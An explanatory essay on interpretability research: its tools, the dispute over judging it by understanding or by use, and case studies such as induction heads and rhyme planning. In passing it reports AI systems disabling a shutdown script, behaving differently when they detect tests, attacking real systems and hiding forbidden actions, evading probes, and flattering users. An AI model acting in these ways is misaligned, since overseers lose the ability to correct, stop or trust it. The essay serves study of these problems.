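# What interpretability research contributes: scientific insight, debugging and human oversight

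## What interpretability is and the three uses claimed for it

Interpretability is the study of why machine-learning models behave as they do. Most current work concerns neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and game-playing systems, and much of it examines the numbers a network computes between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the internal parts and steps behind a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal with the network.

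Supporters of interpretability research expect it to teach people about the model or the world, help developers find and fix faults, and help the people responsible for an AI system oversee it better. Each of these benefits could in principle come from studying inputs and outputs alone, so the case for looking inside the model depends on what this adds.

### Why readable numbers do not make a readable network

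A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for tokens (words and pieces of words). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the results on. The weights stay fixed after training, while the intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. Anyone who has the model's files can print all the weights and activations.

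But programmers do not choose the weights. A training procedure starts from random values and adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the outputs improve. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines well enough to teach them. Once the network is trained, however, its makers can explain how it tells a cat from a dog only by pointing at its millions of weights.

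They think the reason is that some skills cannot be reduced to a few rules. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out much of what matters. Similarly, a network that recognises everyday objects has learned countless facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them, and no compact formula generates these facts. This is an argument against a short and complete account of a large network, but not against partial accounts of single behaviours, which most interpretability research seeks.

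The opacity comes more from training than from the network format. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines a small network that a language model wrote weight by weight to play the computer game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differ from zero, its units work as on/off switches, and a short program reproduces its moves. A trained network has no such design behind it. Language models can now extract some information from the raw weights of small trained networks too, but this is mostly the layout of the input and seldom what the network will do.

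One way to break a network into understandable parts is to study each neuron, a unit that contributes a single number to the activations, by looking up which inputs make that number large. Sharkey and colleagues explain that this is difficult because single neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them, which works as long as few concepts occur at once. Each concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call such a direction a feature. The term still lacks an agreed formal definition, and some concepts may not correspond to a single direction.

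### The main tools

White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The outputs include any chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This reasoning does not necessarily match the computation that led to the answer.

Feature attributions show which parts of an input mattered for an output. ("Feature" here means a pixel or a word, not a direction in activation space.) For an image, the result is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the influential pixels. Some methods need the model's weights because they compute a gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Others cover up parts of the input and record how the output changes, which requires only black-box access. Sharkey and colleagues note that a gradient is only an approximation and can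 misjudge the effect of a large change, and that covering up parts of the input creates unnatural inputs to which the model may react oddly.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest version in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) computes the score z = w·h + b. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a fitted weight in w, sums the products and adds an offset b. A score above zero indicates harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers first used probes to find what information a network holds, and where, before developers turned them into monitors. An accurate probe establishes that the information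 is present, but Naseem (2026) stresses in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that the model may not use it to produce an answer.

With a probe, someone must name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features without labels. It is a second network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out in essentially this form:

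f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here x is an activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns it into f(x), usually a longer list of m numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns f(x) back into x̂, an approximation of x. E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of offsets, and σ is a simple function such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, hence a candidate feature, and the matching number in f(x) is its strength. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

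L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between each number in the original activation and the corresponding number in the rebuilt one. The term ‖f(x)‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in f(x). The researcher picks λ, a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the objective needs the reconstruction error because the encoder could otherwise produce tidy labels that lose the original activation. It also needs the penalty, because the encoder could otherwise use a little of many features on every input.

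The penalty also distorts the strengths that the SAE assigns to features, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows with a simple example. Suppose there is one feature, its true strength is 1, and λ is 1. If the SAE assigns it strength a, the objective is (1 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = ½. The SAE therefore assigns the feature half its true strength, even though it could have reconstructed the input perfectly. After training, people or language models read the inputs on which a feature is strongest and propose a label for it, such as "drug interactions". The label is a hypothesis and may be wrong.

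Steering changes activations instead of reading them. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, or subtract from them, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In the usual recipe they average the activations at one layer over prompts that show the behaviour, average them again over prompts that do not, and take the difference. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

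| Text the model processes | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two cautious medical answers | (2, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 3) |
| Two careless medical answers | (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Steering vector for caution | | (2, −1, 1) |

A new question produces the activation (0, 2, 1) at the same layer. At strength 0.5, the researchers add half the vector, and the later layers continue from (1, 1.5, 1.5). If they subtract half the vector instead, the later layers continue from (−1, 2.5, 0.5), which should make the answer more careless. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes an early version of the method, which uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token, from a version that averages over many pairs and adds it at every token of the reply. Even with many pairs, the vector will partly encode length if all the cautious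 answers are also longer. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, shared words and answer format as other unintended differences that the vector can encode.

Two recent tools produce ordinary prose. One is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive in tone, and then add the other model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. They train the oracle on questions with known answers and on predicting the words just before or after the point where an activation arose. An oracle trained this way may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. When this happens, a person could have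 learned as much by reading the text.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) can be trained without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. As in an SAE, training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activation, but an NLA uses prose in place of the list f(x). That objective doesn't require the prose to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's account for general readers, warns that the descriptions sometimes include invented details.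 Readers can check statements about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for statements about the model's internal reasoning. For that reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* grades descriptions as plausible or implausible and avoids the word "true".

### Three contributions and their conditions of success

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) sorts the audiences for interpretability by what each can do with it. Developers can change training data, clinicians can check a model's reasoning against their own, users can override an output, and auditors can enforce rules. Scientific insight, debugging and human oversight all fit this list if scientists are added to it.

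Scientific insight benefits researchers, and in time anyone who draws on their knowledge. It succeeds when a person can explain or predict something they couldn't before. That may be something about the model itself or about the world, since a network that predicts protein structure could contain regularities that no biologist has noticed. Debugging benefits developers, and it succeeds when they find or fix a fault. Oversight benefits the people responsible for a system's use, such as doctors, safety officers or regulators, and the people the system affects. It succeeds when those responsible make better decisions about whether to trust, stop or correct the system. A tool that only makes people more suspicious doesn't achieve this, because stopping a sound system is also a mistake. Researchers disagree about which contribution matters most.

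In a hypothetical case, a hospital's chatbot for patients occasionally tells people who take the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for back pain. This advice is wrong because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding.

A researcher trains a probe on the model's activations and finds that it separates dangerous drug combinations from harmless ones, even in conversations where the chatbot gives the wrong answer. She then uses an SAE to find a feature that is strong when patients sound anxious. She suspects that this feature pushes the model towards reassurance, and correctly predicts that the same question in a neutral tone will produce the right warning. This is a scientific success, but it has not made the chatbot any less dangerous. Subtracting the reassurance direction might fix the fault, do nothing, or cause the chatbot to frighten patients whose medicines are harmless.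 Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, use the term "knowledge-action gap" for the difference between what a model's activations encode and what its output expresses. They point out that the European Union's AI Act and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration rest on the premise that interpretability lets people correct errors as well as detect them.

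A developer can also repair a fault without learning what caused it, for example by adding several hundred correct answers about warfarin to the training data and training the model further. Even if the fault then disappears from every test, the hospital's pharmacist has no better idea than before whether to trust the chatbot's next answer about lithium.

Or suppose nobody explains or repairs the fault, but the hospital runs the probe on every conversation and sends the suspicious ones to the pharmacist, who withholds the bad answers. This improves oversight without changing the model, but only if the alarms are right often enough. A pharmacist who receives forty false alarms a day will start to click past them. Even a correct explanation can do harm at this stage, if it sounds so technical that a doctor accepts an answer she would otherwise have checked.

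### Faithfulness, simulatability, baselines and uplift

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what causes the model's behaviour. An explanation such as "the chatbot reassures anxious patients" may sound convincing and still be false. Orgad and colleagues describe testing faithfulness by changing the internal part that the explanation singles out and checking whether the predicted behaviour changes while unrelated behaviour stays the same. They treat understandability as a separate quality. A printout of every weight and multiplication would be perfectly faithful, but no doctor could use it.

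Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do on a changed input. In the procedure from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person sees a question, the model's answer and an explanation, then infers what the model would answer to other questions, or declines where the explanation gives no guidance. A good explanation has generality (it supports predictions about inputs beyond the original one) and precision (those predictions match what the model does). Because people can often guess a model's answers without an explanation, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure how useful an explanation is. It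 treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model standing in for one.

A baseline is the simpler method that a tool must beat to show that it adds value. For the hospital's chatbot, a developer could ask the warfarin question in fifty different wordings and read the replies, or have a second language model check them. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers too often compare their methods only with one another. They call this "grading on a curve" and ask for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

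Uplift is how much a tool improves an investigator's or user's success when added to what that person already has. If 6 of 20 investigators find the warfarin fault with their usual methods, and 9 of 20 comparable investigators find it when they also have an SAE, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Anthropic tested its natural-language autoencoders this way, comparing auditors who had the tool with auditors who didn't. Providing uplift is different from beating a baseline. An SAE that finds fewer faults than fifty rewordings of a question can still provide uplift if it finds some that the rewordings miss.

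## Arguments over whether to judge the research by understanding or by use

An interpretability paper can explain a fault correctly without helping the developer, who could have fixed it just as quickly by rewording the prompt. Researchers disagree about whether such a paper is a success, and this affects which projects they start and which ones laboratories fund.

The disagreement became public in December 2025. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It urged other researchers to pick practical problems and measure their progress on them. Four days later, Gao (2025) defended complete understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself, not for his team at OpenAI. Bau (2025) then argued in *In Defense of Curiosity*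 for asking questions that have no practical use.

### Why researchers distrust their own sense of progress

Those who favor judging the research by use argue first that researchers easily fool themselves. The DeepMind team's main evidence is its own work in 2024, much of which it spent on SAEs, hoping to turn any activation into a readable list of features. Nanda says in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had a number it could improve, but that he learned little in the first half of that year about whether the technique was useful. The team had also expected classifiers built from readable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false.

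Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback to stay healthy, and nobody else in this dispute contests it, although one team's disappointment doesn't establish a general rule. They disagree about where the feedback can come from.

### Can measures inside the field supply the feedback?

The DeepMind team thinks that reconstruction error, the usual measure for SAEs, cannot show how useful an SAE is. An SAE that rebuilt every activation perfectly from a few readable features would be a major success, but the team considers this highly unrealistic. If a new design cut the error from 20% to 15%, nobody would know what more a person could do or predict as a result, or how low the error must fall before anyone can rely on the explanations. Orgad and colleagues contrast this with mainstream machine learning, where a new method must show gains on benchmarks that most researchers accept.

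Gao replies that researchers can devise much more demanding internal tests. In one, they use only a feature's written explanation to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each input, replace the real activations with these predictions, and check whether the network performs as well as before. If the explanation is "drug interactions" but the feature also responds to recipes, the predictions will be wrong on recipes and the network should perform worse.

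Another test applies to circuits, groups of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. Researchers hold every part outside the circuit at its average value and check whether the behaviour persists. Gao reports circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons that pass a version of this test. A well-known circuit from 2022, for a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, contains over two dozen attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the older circuit comes from an ordinary model.

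These tests answer part of the objection, because an explanation with a perfect score could stand in for the thing it explains. But according to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that researchers have thought of, so they have to use weaker ones. A middling score on a weaker test is about as hard to interpret as a middling reconstruction error. Gao points out that AI capabilities have also advanced quickly under imperfect measures, although nobody has a precise definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The comparison seems weaker than he suggests, because anyone can look up which problems a model solved to score 60% on a mathematics exam, while it is much less clear what an explanation has captured when it preserves 60% of a network's performance.

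### North Stars and proxy tasks

If researchers can't judge their progress by internal measures, they might be able to judge it by tasks outside the field. The DeepMind team works backwards from its overall aim, that the arrival of AGI goes well. It first picks a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help, such as stopping future models from acting differently when people test them. Since nobody can experiment on future models, the team then picks a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal. In this example, the proxy task is to stop a current model from changing its behaviour when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector for this when they audited their model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team considers a proxy task good enough if success on it would make a researcher believe that the North Star was closer.

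Another of the team's examples concerns fine-tuning data with a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as a hint that the model is in training. The North Star is to control what a model learns from such data. The proxy task is to train a model on data in which every example contains the cue and, without editing the data, keep the model from learning it. The researchers the team supervised tried several ideas that failed before they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations.

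The obvious danger is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark made of such cases and miss every model that deceives strategically. The team recommends repeatedly asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, testing on other kinds of data, and changing the task when it no longer tracks the goal.

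Even the evaluation-awareness task has this weakness. If a model behaves worse after researchers subtract a vector for "this is a test", they may have uncovered its true tendencies. But the vector may also have encoded something about misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but considers it important to check.

So researchers can still fool themselves, now about what a task represents. But the premise holds in a weaker form, because outsiders can inspect a task and object to it, which they can't easily do with someone's feeling of having understood a network.

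#### Trying the simplest method first

Under its rule of "method minimalism", the team starts with simple tools, such as prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing and steering, and builds something complicated only when these fail. It illustrates the rule with a study of shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal when a message told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. The shutdown script was also in the terminal, and the model sometimes disabled it, occasionally even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

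A model that resists being shut down before it finishes its assigned problems can look like it is trying to preserve itself. Researchers at DeepMind investigated one such case by reading the model's chain of thought rather than studying its internals, which would have taken a lot of work. They concluded that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model. The DeepMind team no longer considers white-box methods inherently more rigorous than black-box ones.

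#### Proxy tasks that test understanding

The team concedes that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. More generally, any non-trivial prediction that could turn out false can serve as such a test. For example, if a single direction in activation space controls a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests.

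The team insists that the prediction go beyond the field's own vocabulary. It considers "this feature seems to represent evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than "adding a vector built from prompts about tests increases blackmail".

With this concession, the two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. A curious researcher who checks predictions against behaviour already does most of what the DeepMind team asks. The camps still disagree about whether the subject has to matter for safety and how long a researcher may explore before producing a test. The team aims for two weeks of exploration, after which the researcher should look for a proxy task, and it recommends at most one extension.

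Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, works differently. According to the DeepMind post, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" persona is, and ran for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers eventually found a direction that seemed to represent the persona. Only then could they test whether holding this direction at a high value makes the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before that. The DeepMind team answers that Lindsey's group gets early access to new models, where there is a lot to find, and has unusually good judgement, so most researchers shouldn't copy its approach. That may be right, but the DeepMind team bases the two-week limit on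 its experience of managing projects, not on a comparison between short and long explorations.

### Does the task metric crowd out understanding?

The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), thinks the compromise is unstable. He describes two ways to score research, by what people have learned about a model and by how much a chosen metric has improved. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. In his view, a team that tries to use both will end up using only the metric, because "the metric moved" is much easier to recognise as progress. Researchers then have to compete with black-box methods, which avoid the extra burden of working with internals, and they drop the projects that lose, regardless of what those projects taught them.

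The DeepMind team's rules partly answer this question. When a project aims to produce understanding, the team asks for a confirmed prediction but doesn't require the method to outperform others. In one such project, researchers studied what a model learns from being trained to reason. They had the version from before this training write the solutions, and used the reasoning version only to signal when to go back and reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning version's performance, which supports the hypothesis that the training largely teaches the model when to use skills it already has.

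Still, yogesh has a point about priorities. According to the same post, most contributions to safety are methods, because findings about today's models rarely apply directly to future ones. The team had discovered that models internally mark the people and things they can recall facts about, which is relevant to why chatbots invent answers. The team values this discovery mainly as evidence that SAEs are good at finding unexpected things.

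His main example is less convincing, because it shows that a tool is unreliable rather than that a metric displaced understanding. He argues that natural-language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and the description may include reasoning that never took place. But a description of imaginary reasoning would also mislead an auditor, and it would score poorly on a well-designed task.

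So far, there is little evidence that practical work has displaced other interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues describe nearly the opposite in academic publishing, where a new method can be enough for acceptance and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* (2025) estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff work on that approach, while its *Other interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for a mixed category that includes pragmatic work. Both estimates are rough, and some researchers are counted in both. The DeepMind team itself finds it hard to say whether reverse engineering is overcrowded.

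### The actionability standard

In May 2026 Orgad and colleagues proposed a broader standard for judging interpretability research by its use. They call work actionable if its insights into a model help people decide how to pursue a goal outside the field. The insight must lead someone to a decision they would not have made otherwise. A finding that leads only to another interpretability experiment doesn't count, and neither does a repair the developer would have made anyway. The DeepMind team cares most about the safety of future systems, but this standard also covers better performance, a doctor's decision to override a model, and what chess players learn from a machine.

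Actionability comes in degrees, along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, and validation is how well evidence supports the action's usefulness. Three invented results about the hospital chatbot that gives wrong advice on warfarin show the difference:

| What the researchers report | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| A feature for patients' anxiety "could inform safer medical chatbots" | Low | Low |
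| Developers should subtract half the reassurance direction whenever a patient asks about medicines | High | Low |
| The same instruction, plus a trial in which wrong answers about warfarin fell from 12 in 200 to 2 in 200 and other answers stayed as good | High | High |

Under this standard, researchers should also name the people who will act, because different people need different kinds of output. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs, and has no use for the fact that layers 7 and 9 interact. An engineer who runs a chatbot needs explanations of its errors, and a regulator needs a summary of the whole system.

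Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability as evidence that the field falls short. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. That share is striking for a workshop devoted to the subject, and it could well be higher elsewhere. But one reviewer's flag was enough to count a paper, and the lack of a flag doesn't show that the remaining 78.2% were actionable. The figure reflects reviewers' dissatisfaction more than how often research leads to action. Orgad and colleagues also use evidence from citations, which addresses that question more directly.

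A more serious difficulty is that a paper's score can change with time. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of language models as a memory that stores keys and values. Orgad and colleagues place this work low on both dimensions because it recommended no specific action. Other researchers later built on it to edit individual facts in a model. A reviewer applying the standard in 2021 could not have distinguished the paper from work that would never prove useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that exploratory work is essential and that actionability is a measure, not a condition every paper must meet immediately. That is a sensible way to assess a field over ten years, but it gives little guidance on whether to fund a particular exploratory project.

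### The case for understanding without a known use

Bau divides his laboratory's research by motive. Some of it is adversarial and tries to detect when a model's output differs from what the model internally represents. Some aims at what he calls empowerment, which means helping people understand AI and learn from it, so that they don't stop thinking for themselves. He considers empowerment his most important motive, but the essay defends a scientific one. For thousands of years people have had only one clear example of rational thought, the human mind. Now they have another, and they can take it apart and inspect every calculation. Bau wants researchers to use this opportunity to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even without a practical reason.

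He makes the case through the history of glass. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were using their craft to make spectacles, which were extremely useful. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses from Murano glass and improved the newly invented spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian Senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the spyglass at the sky, which had no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

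A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long thought about the great questions of his time and hoped that the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, revised the essay, and wrote that he does not recommend "idle random musings". The revised story supports curiosity guided by a clear question. It also includes the kind of feedback that the DeepMind team asks for, because Galileo's observations bore on an existing dispute and other astronomers could repeat them. The only demand that would have ruled out his observations is the one for a link to safety.

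Others argue that nobody can foresee the benefits of a breakthrough. A commenter on the DeepMind post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans likely to work within ten years. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds the examples of number theory, which people thought irrelevant until modern encryption needed it, and neural networks, which researchers once mocked as a dead end.

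The DeepMind team concedes that this "might be true". It says its members disagree, and it wants some fraction of the field to follow pure curiosity. It still recommends practical work to the next researcher who has to choose, because it thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its results justify. Conceding the point is better than denying it, because lists like the one from Potts are a good reason not to demand a known payoff from everyone. But the lists can't settle how many people should work without one, since they contain only the obscure subjects that became important, and nobody keeps a list of those that stayed obscure.

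#### The case for complete understanding

Gao values understanding largely because it will be useful later. He compares current methods to debugging by printing a few values each time a program runs, which takes many runs and can mislead. With a debugger, the programmer sees at once how many assumptions were wrong. Gao expects the difference to matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to may give identical answers in every test. Understanding should also stay useful longer, because developers who don't know why a safety measure works can't tell when a new kind of model will break it.

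One commenter on Gao's essay argues that its goal is unattainable because an AI system absorbs a great deal of the world's detail, and no human can hold all of it. Even someone who looked up only the details relevant to a given question would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Gao could instead ask only for answers that are more robust than those of other methods, but this is also hard in practice, for instance because other parts of a network can compensate when researchers switch one off. The commenter also sees little reason to call such a modest aim ambitious.

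Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but argues that it is worth pursuing because success would be very valuable. Another commenter adds that training a model against a warning signal rewards the model for hiding whatever the signal detects, so simple tools become less useful the more developers rely on them. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, but nobody yet understands a large model well enough to test this.

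### Doubts about the whole enterprise

The philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges both camps. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the concept is unclear and that people want interpretability mostly as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often pursue in other ways. Her argument is strong when applied to debugging, because developers can often repair a fault without explaining it. It is much weaker when applied to scientific insight, because there the goal is the explanation itself.

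In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticize the attempt to explain neural networks from their smallest parts upwards. They argue that large AI models, like the weather or the brain, are complex systems that people can't reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that years of effort have produced little. They prefer to work from the top down, studying patterns spread across many neurons. This approach still requires access to a model's activations, so their argument doesn't support relying on inputs and outputs alone.

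Potts answers this kind of pessimism by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Biologists study much less convenient objects and are not discouraged. But recording every number in a network would not resolve Lillicrap and Kording's worry that no short description captures what it has learned. Biology is encouraging because biologists explain a great deal about organisms without fully explaining any one of them. The DeepMind team has a similar picture of networks, in which some legible structure underlies the main behaviours and a long tail of messy rules of thumb also affects performance. If this is right, the complexity argument counts heavily against Gao's goal but only lightly against partial explanations.

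Potts also answers the complaint that interpretability has not improved AI. He gives examples such as Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. More questionably, he counts any close analysis of how networks learn and behave as interpretability, including informal work guided by intuition. With a definition this broad, the complaint could hardly be true, and the examples no longer show what the specialised tools add.

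Potts is more critical of the field's record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. As far as is publicly known, nobody foresaw the problem or found the fix by analysing the model's internals. In August 2025 Potts wrote that he still could not point to a success story in safety. He would nonetheless invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

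### Anthropic's change of priorities

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for urgency in 2025. It argues that problems are much harder to detect in a model when nobody knows why it acts as it does, so developers could end up with systems that seek power or deceive people but show no visible signs of it. Amodei also mentions misuse, for example in biological weapons, and industries such as finance that can't use AI where the law requires explanations. According to the online reference work Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

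Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's team had changed its priorities. The team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities now include monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

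One reason for the change is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise from training. This also has a practical motive, because alignment training often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts, and developers would like to predict when that will happen.

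Amodei and Lindsey have much the same goal of finding problems that a model's outputs don't reveal. But the team no longer treats a complete account of the network as the main way to find them. Part of the new work explains misbehaviour that has already happened, which falls short of reliable detection.

Anthropic's team has moved towards Google DeepMind's position a year later, but partly for a different reason. In 2025 the DeepMind team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that written reasoning is becoming a worse source of information. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less informative for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It still makes sense to try the simplest method first, but it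 will fail more often. If Gemini had disabled the shutdown script without writing down why, the researchers would have needed another way to find out that it was confused.

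## Case studies of what has been learned about how models work

The dispute over priorities is partly about what the field has already achieved. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos (2020) complained that researchers relied too much on intuitions about individual examples, and asked them to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Four later findings give some idea of how far researchers have done so. In each, they changed something inside a model and recorded how its output changed.

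### Induction heads

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training, an ability researchers call in-context learning. If a story mentions "Ottoline Varga" once and "Ottoline" comes up again a page later, the model will probably continue with "Varga", even if the name never appeared in its training data. People had observed this ability but couldn't say which parts of the network produced it.

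An induction head is an attention head that searches the earlier text for the current token and makes whatever followed it last time more likely. In March 2022 Anthropic published *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, which explored the hypothesis that these heads are the main mechanism behind in-context learning. It also reported an abrupt change early in training, during which the heads form and models become much better at using their context. When the researchers switched the heads off in small models, in-context learning got much worse. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, so it remained unclear how much of their in-context learning, such as learning a new task from three examples, comes from this kind of copying.

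### Planning a rhyme

Language models write one token at a time, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise rhymes, writing most of a line before selecting a word that rhymes and makes sense. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely reply was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

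Researchers examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses features to imitate what the model's layers do to their input. This let them trace how features in one layer strengthen features in later ones and draw the result as an attribution graph. To their surprise, the graph for "rabbit" showed that the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the model began the second line.

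So far they had only a correlation. The line break comes right after the rhyme sound, so activations there could predict the last word simply because they still carry that sound, and the model might never use them. A plan should also have consequences, which the researchers tested:

| If the model plans its rhyme | What the researchers changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The planned word should control the end of the line | They weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature, at one token after another | The last word was affected only when they did this at the line break |
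| The plan should shape the words before the rhyme | They weakened the "rabbit" features and had the model write the line again | The line led up to "habit" instead |
| The effect should extend to other poems | They added a "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems | The line ended in the added word in 70% of cases |

After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model with the "green" feature added wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green," although nothing in the first line suggested a meadow. The account explains the couplet because it specifies which part of the model matters, where it matters and what it affects, and each of these claims could have turned out false.

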